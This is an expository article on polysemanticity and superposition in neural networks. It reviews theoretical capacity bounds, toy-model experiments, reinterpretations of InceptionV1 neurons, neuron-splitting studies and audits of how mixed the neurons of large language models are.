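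For a million features with ten active, the formulas give roughly 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions. The error criterion matters because all the ANDs involving a feature share one reading of it, so a bad reading can spoil many of them at once. The vector can be narrow, but the network needs 500 billion nonlinear units to read it and compute the ANDs.

In a transformer, the residual stream stores features and the MLPs do much of the computing. By the calculation behind the table's storage column, Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional stream could hold more than 10²⁷ features if only two were active at a time. Each of the model's MLPs has about 176 million 16-bit weights, which could specify at most about 110 million arbitrary ANDs.

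Neither number estimates what the model contains. Many more than two features are active in a real stream, which drastically lowers its capacity, and training surely doesn't use every bit. Still, a storage channel can in principle be packed far more tightly than a layer of neurons that computes.

If the residual width stays the same, doubling an MLP's hidden width doubles its weights and so roughly doubles the number of features it could compute. A network that used all of this capacity would have about as many features per neuron as before.

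### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have trained a network with such weights. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is active, so the average over all the features is 0.083, and the trained network's error was lower than this.

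*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) attributed the advantage to a side effect of the setup. The network embedded the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried this embedding around the neurons to the output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, each output also received traces of the other inputs, and the neurons could lower the loss by cancelling these traces. In effect, the neurons were trained to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the unwanted mixing.

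When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without mixing, its loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution. As they increased the size of random mixing matrices, the advantage first grew and then shrank.

The apparent extra functions were mostly a linear correction. The evidence for this is good, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. The exact mechanism is less clear. A solution Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M beat the obvious one but did not match the trained network.

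Heimersheim, an author of this critique, later co-wrote *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which describes a version that does seem to compute in superposition. This version removes the residual connection and with it the mixing. Trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. It computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. The obvious solution's loss was 28 times higher than this network's.

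In this network, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is activated by 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another's neurons, the network's strongest output was the second feature in every case. The outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, which limits the leakage into inactive features. Although every neuron is polysemantic, the mechanism is simple enough that the table of combinations and three numbers are all one needs to build a network whose loss is only 13% higher.

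So there is still evidence that trained networks can compute in superposition, but in a weaker form than the theorems might suggest. The trained networks computed twice as many functions as they had neurons, with about two features active at a time, under an unusual loss. Borobia and colleagues found a similar dependence on the loss in 400 small networks. Training on squared error produced interference at least 18 times the theoretical minimum, while training on the fourth power of the error came within 0.02% of it. Language models train on neither loss, so it is hard to say which result is more relevant to them.

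### The circuits that training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, usually three of them active at a time. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so only neurons could be in short supply. The networks solved the task but did not learn the sparse connections described by Hänni and colleagues. Instead, every neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25.

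For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input active, their activations are:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Both weights positive | Only weight 1 positive | Only weight 2 positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

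Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives the exact AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over all its neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error is proportional to k²/m for m neurons, which is a smaller error than the sparse construction gives when few inputs are active. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

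A layer may need little training to compute pairwise ANDs. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND linearly readable, and Newgas got a similar readout after freezing the first layer at random values. Finding "A and B" in a layer with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses this combination. Shi and colleagues do report more specific structure in small networks trained on particular lists of ANDs, where the weights show the routing that Adler and Shavit proposed.

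Newgas also trained networks with 5,000 and 10,000 neurons, more than the 4,950 pairs, so each AND could have had its own neuron. The networks still spread every AND over all their neurons. Newgas suggests that weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights, contributes to this, because the penalty is smaller for many small weights than for a few large ones.

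## Mixed neurons without a shortage of width

Newgas's largest networks mixed their neurons even though they were wide enough to keep every AND separate, so a mixed neuron doesn't prove that its layer is too narrow. Mixing has other causes, and extra width helps with only some of them.

### Features that don't line up with the neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles. If each feature lies along a neuron's axis, both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the two directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' values become

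a₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

a₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, so someone inspecting them would call them polysemantic. But the features don't interfere with each other, because (a₁ + a₂)/√2 equals f₁ and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 equals f₂.

Finding the rotation would help, but widening this layer would not, because it already has a dimension for each feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a rotation can separate all the features only if there are no more features than dimensions, so finding such a rotation also rules out superposition.

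In the residual stream, where no axis is special, rotated features are what one should expect. An MLP is different because it applies the nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Take the rotated example again, pass both values through ReLU, and read f₁ as √2·a₂ and f₂ as √2·(a₁ − a₂), which is correct whenever only one feature is active:

| f₁ | f₂ | a₁ after ReLU | a₂ after ReLU | f₁ read back | f₂ read back |
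|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When both features are active, the readout misses f₁ and returns f₂ at twice its strength. If features can take a range of values, no decoder can recover the original values, because f₂ alone with a value of 2 produces the same activations. If the features were aligned with the neurons, ReLU would leave their positive values unchanged, which creates an incentive to align them during training.

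That reason can be weak, though. The rotated layer makes a mistake only when both features are active, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is independently active 1% of the time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that noise in training, or regularisation (a penalty added to the training loss), may outweigh such a rare error. It describes messy solutions with a low but not minimal loss as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. However, it doesn't demonstrate this in a real model, and it says superposition probably still causes a substantial fraction of the mixing that people observe.

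### Accidents of training

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance while other neurons stay unused. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a small network much like the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues. The network receives one of n features at a time, encodes it in m hidden neurons, and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx). Its training loss includes a penalty of strength λ on the absolute size of the hidden activations.

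Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. Reconstruction pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength. Weights above a threshold of λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as the feature's direction Wᵢ approaches length one, so more weights fall below it until only one is left, usually the one that started largest.

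In a layer of m neurons, any two features, say dogs and aeroplanes, have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them is no longer represented by that neuron. If the signs differ, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. With n features, there are about n²/2 pairs, and about half of the pairs that start on the same neuron stay there, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about n²/(4m).

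Lecomte and colleagues trained the network on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell with width as predicted, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Neurons | Mixed neurons | Features on a mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 13% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% |

Widening the layer helps here, but slowly. Reducing the expected number of mixed neurons to one takes n²/4 neurons for n features, or 2.5 billion neurons for 100,000 features. An inspector who can tolerate 1% of features sharing a neuron needs about 50 neurons per feature, which is still five million neurons.

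Changing the training may take fewer resources. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training for a few more steps, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives some direct evidence that the starting point matters. A network whose average initial neuron bias was negative became about as monosemantic as the best network trained with a penalty on activations, and it reached a lower loss.

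The penalty makes neurons cleaner in one study and causes mixing in the other, but the two results are compatible. Without the penalty, the hidden space of Lecomte and colleagues' network would have no special axes, and every neuron would respond a little to every feature. The penalty aligns the features with the neurons, leaving only the accidental pairs mixed. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same work, adds that noise in the neurons' activations can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

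I would not carry the numbers over to language models.

The toy network's inputs never contain two features at once, and a commenter on the report predicted that mixing would drop sharply if they did. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needs measuring. They also concede that this kind of penalty is uncommon in practice. Each mixed neuron in their network represents one feature with positive values and another with negative values. An ordinary ReLU neuron has no negative outputs, and a gated neuron that mixed features this way would look unmixed to anyone who counted its positive and negative values separately.

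### Computations that need mixed neurons

Some computations require neurons that combine unrelated inputs. Suppose a layer has to output the product of two independent numbers, x and y. If each neuron depends on only x or only y, the layer can output only a function of x plus a function of y, and no such sum equals xy. So some neurons must depend on both, however wide the layer is.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four ReLU neurons trained to multiply two inputs, x and y. It learned to take the difference between a function of x + y and a function of x − y, which works because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Four ReLU neurons can compute a crude version, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2, which is exact when one input is 1 and the other lies between −1 and 1. One neuron is easy to describe in terms of x + y, but someone who varied one input at a time would see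 it fire when x is large and also when y is large, and might call it polysemantic. There is no superposition, because the problem has only two dimensions.

A neuron may also mix features because they are correlated. If skis almost always appear with snow in a set of photographs, a network can use one neuron for both with little increase in loss. A wider layer would separate them only if the exceptions affected the loss enough.

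A network could also identify things by combinations of neurons that mean nothing individually. Three neurons can distinguish eight authors if each author has a different on-off pattern. Each neuron then fires for four of the eight authors, and those four may have nothing in common. A layer with eight neurons would have room for one neuron per author, but training might not lead the network to use them that way. The known constructions of this kind are probably too contrived for training to find, though a model could conceivably learn something similar when it memorises large amounts of patternless data.

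All of this assumes that a direction has one meaning, which grows stronger as the activation grows. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions using steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Adding dimensions would not by itself give such a direction a single meaning. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so the experiments show that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not how often its own features work like this.

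### The cat and car neuron

A neuron may also look mixed because the observer has sorted its inputs into the wrong concepts. A neuron that fires for both baseball bats and the animals called bats may be detecting the word "bat". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that earlier work on mixed neurons did not examine whether the inputs shared a word form.

The same question arises for the best-known mixed neurons in image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts that Olah and colleagues helped popularise the idea of mixed neurons in 2017 with one that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. They took such examples to suggest that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. The most famous example, neuron 4e:55 of the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

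Cammarata, who co-wrote one of the papers that made these examples famous, now considers them misread. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the new interpretation is that 4e:55 detects a V shape. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat excite it. Round faces, balls and wheels push it in the negative direction.

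The earlier interpretation relied partly on synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts to excite a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so the algorithm could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and researchers took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations of real images more closely, and also looked at what makes the neuron's activation negative.

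The round shapes that inhibit the neuron fit the V-shape account, but they are weaker support for it than the variety of V-shaped things that excite the neuron. InceptionV1's ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the next layer receives the same zero for a ball as for anything else that fails to excite the neuron. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) makes this point and adds that the images that most excite and most inhibit a unit often have no visual relationship, especially in later layers.

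Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata now thinks the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and pass this on to the circuits for both cars and dogs. If these accounts are right, a wider layer would not have removed the apparent mixing, because each neuron already had a single function. Cammarata attributes the real messiness of InceptionV1's late layers largely to its architecture, having made nearly all the last-layer neurons readable without enlarging the model.

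### Related steps or arbitrary mixtures

Cammarata proposes that recursive generalization explains most of the apparent mixing that remains. As a neuron develops during training, it begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic. A wider layer might divide these related features among more neurons, but it would not be separating an arbitrary mixture.

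But almost any mixture can be described as a chain of related steps. One of Cammarata's examples, as 高 retells it, runs from rapeseed flowers through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. Suppose there are 100,000 concepts and a reader would accept each one as related to 50 others. Two steps from any concept reach up to 2,500 others, and three steps could reach all of them. A plausible chain is therefore very weak evidence unless someone has shown that arbitrary mixtures don't yield equally plausible ones.

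Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues study what drives a neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they require descriptions that predict when a neuron fires. Prediction is a better standard than plausibility, but it can't by itself show whether a neuron represents one concept or several, because "cats and cars" could predict a neuron's firing well even if the pairing were arbitrary. A unifying description has to predict something that the list "cats and cars" does not.

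It is easy to test whether neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes or cats and cars. If it detects V shapes, it should fire for open scissors or geese flying in a V, and much less for a car with a rounded front. If it detects cats and cars, the reverse should hold.

For recursive generalization, the order of events during training is more informative. Cammarata's account requires the intermediate steps to come first, so "diy" should excite the neuron before "do it yourself" does. In the kind of accidental collision that Lecomte and colleagues describe, both features have large weights on the neuron from the start, and no intermediate step is necessary. Cammarata followed the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1 and found that they came to respond to things related to what they already responded to. A more convincing version would have judges rate how closely each new response is related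 to the earlier ones, without knowing which sequences are real and which were assembled at random.

Repeating the training from different random weights would also help, because arbitrary pairs of features should change from run to run, while related ones should recur more often than chance. One could also add features to the training data that are independent by construction. Scherlis and colleagues note that a neuron combining such features is polysemantic beyond reasonable doubt, so no chain of associations could explain the combination.

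Narrowing a layer is another way to test whether a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixtures. If so, the narrower layer should have more of them, whereas on Cammarata's account only the coarseness of the concepts should change.

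## Experiments that change the number of neurons

Early experiments on width tested wider layers in image classifiers. In a convolutional network, each neuron (usually called a unit or channel) applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where in the image it fires.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau and colleagues, in *Network Dissection* (2017), used these maps to label units automatically. They compared the region where a unit fires with the region where people see a concept, such as a colour, a texture or an object. For each unit and concept, they divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. They counted the unit as a detector for the concept if the result was above 4%.

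*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) tested the effect of width by tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, from 256 to 768 units. The wider network had more detector units and detected more distinct concepts, but its accuracy at recognising scenes was half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. A longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also describes a network with every convolutional layer except the first tripled. That network detected many more concepts than the original, and its accuracy was about half a point higher.

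These counts are weak evidence of how readable each unit is. If one unit in four is a detector at both widths, tripling the width triples the number of detectors without making any unit more readable. The wide networks also had no fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer. They averaged each unit's activation map and predicted the class directly from the averages. This could encourage units to become detectors even in a layer of the original width.

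The 4% threshold is also lenient. If the unit's region and the concept's region each cover 100 pixels, the unit passes when the regions share only eight. A unit that fires for several unrelated things can therefore count as a detector of one of them. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units passed in ResNet, the network that did best on this measure. It also criticizes the method for not testing whether removing a unit makes the network worse at handling the concept.

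Studying neurons one at a time can miss structure that involves several of them. In 2019, researchers trained image networks of different widths to the same test accuracy and visualised what the whole hidden layer responds to. Individual neurons in the wide networks were not interpretable, but groups of neurons were. The wide hidden layers also held more information about the input than the narrow ones and were a better starting point for learning new tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that larger vision models were no easier for people to interpret, though larger models usually differ in more than their width.

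### Widening a network with known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger used artificial features in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, so they could check every neuron against a complete list of features. Each input has 512 features, of which eight are active on average. A fixed random projection compresses the features into 64 numbers. A layer of ReLU neurons takes these numbers as input, and the network is trained to output the original 512 values. One can change the number of neurons without changing the 64-number bottleneck, much as one could widen a transformer's MLPs without widening its residual stream.

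To score a neuron, they activated each feature on its own and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising as the networks got wider, whereas the loss fell only until there were as many neurons as features and then hardly changed. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the largest networks would have reached a higher share with longer training.

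Even with 1,024 neurons, enough for each of the 512 features to have two of its own, some of the trained networks were mostly polysemantic. Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had one that was nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Newgas's wide networks, which spread every AND over all their neurons, may also have learned one of several solutions that work about equally well.

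The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably stop a neuron from firing when its input is only interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron fired at first. A small weight decay on the biases then moved them slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire and learn. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

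Even in networks with fewer neurons than features, this intervention made a large share of the neurons monosemantic. It had no visible effect on the loss in networks with up to 128 neurons, slightly increased the loss in those with 256 to 512, and reduced it in those with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. The losses are consistent with this, but the learning-rate experiment shows that networks with plenty of neurons can also be polysemantic.

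Adding neurons did not remove every mixed neuron. The steered networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. The size of this group grew with the bottleneck, from 33 neurons for a 32-dimensional input to 65 for 64 dimensions and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons pass on a rough copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust its confidence in its answers.

Crowding in the input also limited how monosemantic the other neurons could be. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall once about 16 features were active at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. An MLP that reads from a crowded residual stream might have the same problem, however many neurons it has.

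Adding neurons also adds weights and compute. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest fraction raised the loss considerably. For the same compute, a narrower layer with all its connections did better than a wider layer with some removed.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success with a different way of removing connections. They start with a small network that has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and proceed as follows:

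1. Train the network until it has nearly converged.
2. Replace each neuron with two or more copies and divide its inputs among them, so that no two copies share an input. A neuron that reads 32 inputs becomes, for example, two neurons that read 16 each.
3. Give each copy the original bias and output weights. This adds output weights, so delete the smallest weights in the network until the number of nonzero weights is back to what it was.
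4. Continue training, and give the unsplit network the same amount of extra training for comparison.

The split changes what the network computes because the ReLU now acts on each of two partial sums instead of on their total. The extra training lets the network adapt to this change.

#### The Boolean tasks

In the simplest task, the network receives 32 binary inputs in eight groups of four and has to decide whether all four inputs in at least one group are on. Each group forms a clause, the AND of its four inputs, and each clause is one feature. One neuron can detect a clause with positive weights and a negative bias.

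With eight neurons, the unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Splitting it into 16 neurons raised accuracy to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were split at random.

The unsplit network had eight neurons, enough for one per clause, but its weights showed a clear pattern for only four of the eight clauses. Training had therefore failed to find a solution that was possible with eight neurons, and the additional neurons seem to have made a good solution easier to find. Kong and colleagues instead attribute the unsplit network's low accuracy to having too few neurons for the features. That explanation better fits the networks with up to 32 clauses, where the gains from splitting generally grew with the number of clauses and levelled off beyond about 16.

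Kong and colleagues measured polysemanticity in two ways. One is the total capacity of the features, using the definition of Scherlis and colleagues. The other is the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which is lower when the neurons read more distinct combinations of inputs. For networks that start with eight neurons and have eight clauses, the averages are:

| | Unsplit | Split by clause | Split at random |
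|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both measures improve partly by construction. The total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises its limit. Splitting every neuron in two at random would also roughly halve the average cosine similarity before any further training. Two neurons with different parents would share only a quarter of the inputs, so their dot product would fall to about a quarter of their parents', while the product of their lengths would fall to about half. The measured drop for random splits is no larger than this.

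A more direct test traces which connections the network uses for each clause. After splitting by clause, the share of connections that served two or more clauses was generally smaller. Grouping the inputs by their weights also recovered the true clauses more accurately. Kong and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say the difference is not extreme in every configuration.

#### Why random splits help

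A neuron can confuse two clauses only if it reads all eight of their inputs. If each neuron reads a random half of the inputs, the chance that it reads all eight is about 1 in 2⁸. Because there are also twice as many neurons, the expected number that can confuse the two clauses falls by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. A neuron needs only four inputs to detect a single clause, so a random split destroys harmful combinations much more often than useful ones.

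Splitting each neuron's 32 inputs into two random halves still breaks up many useful combinations, because a given clause's four inputs land in the same half only 10% of the time. The network in the example has eight neurons, so a given clause has a 43% chance of ending up with no neuron that reads all four of its inputs. Kong and colleagues derive how many neurons the original layer needs for every clause to keep at least one such neuron. For eight clauses and a 5% risk of missing one, their formula gives 41 neurons.

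The network presumably detects such clauses by combining several neurons that each respond to part of a clause. In the weight plots, the patterns for individual clauses are indeed more broken up across neurons after a random split. A random split can therefore reduce interference and improve accuracy without making each clause readable from a single neuron.

#### Image classifiers

Most of the image experiments use features from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had already trained, and train only a small classifier on top of them. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the test accuracies in percent were:

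| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Split by estimated feature | Split at random | Random inputs that may overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

Splitting helps a lot when neurons are very scarce, but hardly at all with 64 or more. Results on three other image datasets follow the same trend. Whether neurons are scarce depends on the task. With ten neurons, a random split added 0.8 points when the classifier had to distinguish 40 categories and 5.9 points when it had to distinguish all 100.

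For images, nobody knows the true features, so Kong and colleagues estimated them by grouping inputs with similar weights. Splitting by these groups did no better than splitting at random, and they acknowledge that the groups probably don't match the true features. The estimated groups did much better than random ones in one experiment, where they trained the whole image network instead of using CLIP. With eight neurons and a 512-dimensional input to the classifier, the unsplit network scored 1%, no better than guessing, while a random split scored 14.9% and a split by estimated features scored 42.3%. Since the unsplit network had not learned the task at all, splitting seems to have helped by making training work rather than by reducing interference.

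The last column of the table is a control. It has the same number of neurons and nonzero weights as the random split, but each copy of a neuron draws its inputs independently, so the copies' inputs can overlap. Kong and colleagues conclude that extra neurons are not enough and that the benefit comes from dividing the inputs without overlap. The results support this from 32 neurons upwards, where the control does worse than no split. With eight neurons, however, the control achieves seven of the eight points gained by splitting, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having more neurons.

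This control may help explain why random sparsity failed for Jermyn and colleagues. They also removed connections without ensuring the remaining ones covered the inputs evenly. In addition, their task spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so a neuron that reads only some of them gets a noisier signal.

The study is good evidence that very narrow layers perform better when they spread their weights over more neurons, but weaker evidence about whether the neurons become easier to interpret. In the image classifiers, the only sign of cleaner neurons was a lower cosine similarity, and no person or model tried to describe what the neurons detect. Kong and colleagues present splitting as a way to study interference rather than as an interpretability method, and have not tried it on transformers.

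### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in two kinds of experiment, one that changed its architecture at the same size and one that changed its size.

Early studies of InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable in a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data. The changes were ordinary improvements of the kind researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. InceptionV1 was built before several of these were adopted. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, they include batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the Adam optimiser, both of which make deep models much easier to train.

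The visualisation tools also improved between the two assessments, which could explain part of the gain. Even the original InceptionV1 is reportedly much more readable with the new visualisations. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers still came out messy, so the tools can't account for the whole difference. The number of neurons stayed the same, so if the result holds up, it's strong evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main problem in that layer.

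How much the figure shows depends on what counts as "easily interpretable". The visualisations help a person describe a neuron, but they don't show that the description is right. The evidence would be more convincing if independent judges predicted which new images excite each neuron, without knowing which architecture the neuron came from. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay as a whole little more than a hunch.

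For the second kind of experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, with coarser concepts in the smaller ones. If size means the number of weights and all the layers widen together, the widths span only about a 17-fold range, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

In a more extreme test, according to 高, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection around it, so information can't bypass the 10 neurons. All 10 were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced many neurons that were more specific.

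Cammarata's account predicts this outcome, but the theory of superposition does not clearly predict a different one. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features share dimensions as arbitrary mixtures, and curves and circles are common in photographs. Tom McGrath found that two common features can point in nearly the same direction, which closely resembles one neuron responding to curves at several angles.

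Narrowing a late layer would be more informative, because late layers have to represent rare things such as particular breeds of dog. The smallest members of the 300-fold family come closer to this, since their late layers are presumably narrow too. How much accuracy the narrowed networks lose also matters. A network that has stopped distinguishing breeds has fewer features to fit in, so clean neurons in it would not show that the original features would have fitted.

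### What else changes with width

In all of these experiments, extra neurons eventually stopped helping. In AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts stopped growing noticeably beyond 768 units. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the loss levelled off once there was a neuron for every feature, and in Kong and colleagues' classifiers, splitting gained almost nothing from 64 neurons upwards. Nobody knows where this point lies for a language model, because nobody has a list of its features.

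When neurons are scarce, the artificial tasks produce interference between unrelated features, whereas Cammarata finds coarser concepts. The data may explain much of this apparent disagreement. The features in the artificial tasks are independent of one another, so a network has no broader concept to use in place of two of them. In photographs, many features are related, and a single detector for curves at ten angles is still useful. Text probably contains both related and unrelated features. A model short of neurons could merge several kinds of car into one concept, but it has no obvious way to merge two unrelated phone numbers.

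The effect of width is also hard to isolate because other things change with it. If each neuron keeps all its connections, a wider layer has more weights, so the extra neurons may represent new features. Kong and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of weights, but then each neuron has fewer inputs. A neuron with four inputs is easier to describe than one with 4,000, regardless of the layer's width.

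The results of Jermyn and colleagues depended so strongly on the learning rate that researchers who compared widths at a single rate could mistake the effect of the learning rate for the effect of width. Wide and narrow networks may also need different learning rates to train equally well.

None of these experiments changed the hidden width of a language model's MLPs while keeping its residual width fixed. Comparisons of existing models, such as inneratom-ai's count of the neurons needed per token, use models that differ in both widths and usually in depth. To isolate the effect of hidden width, one would have to train several models at each width, tune the learning rate for each width, and test descriptions of their neurons on text the describer has not seen.

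## How mixed the neurons of large language models are

Researchers can't easily retrain a large language model at several widths, but they can examine the neurons of existing models for signs that there are too few. An MLP has roughly three to four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so it isn't obvious that it should have too few. Until recently, though, most interpretability researchers believed that a model has so many more features than neurons that trying to interpret single neurons is hopeless. Early measurements supported this view. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Several studies from 2026 reached a very different conclusion.

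### One job or several

In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about nine in ten poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two jobs that are related to each other, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The audit has no category for poles with two unrelated jobs, so on this estimate any such poles must be in that last group. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so the last group still contains 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

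A neuron responds to more concepts when weak activations are counted, although Cammarata finds that most of the additional concepts are related to the main one. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him.

Neurons sometimes appear to have a second function because of an error in the tool. When Cammarata examined the "unrelated jobs" of the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had missed this because it only looked at the preceding text. Correcting such errors is fair, but it can also bias the estimate. If researchers look harder at neurons that seem mixed than at neurons that seem clean, they will more often discover that a mixed-looking neuron is clean than the reverse, and the estimated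 share of clean neurons will rise whatever the true share is. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts similarly considers it little more than a hunch.

Tigges and colleagues group each neuron's firings into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Two firings can therefore belong to the same mode even if the texts seem to have little in common. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. The others have a few modes.

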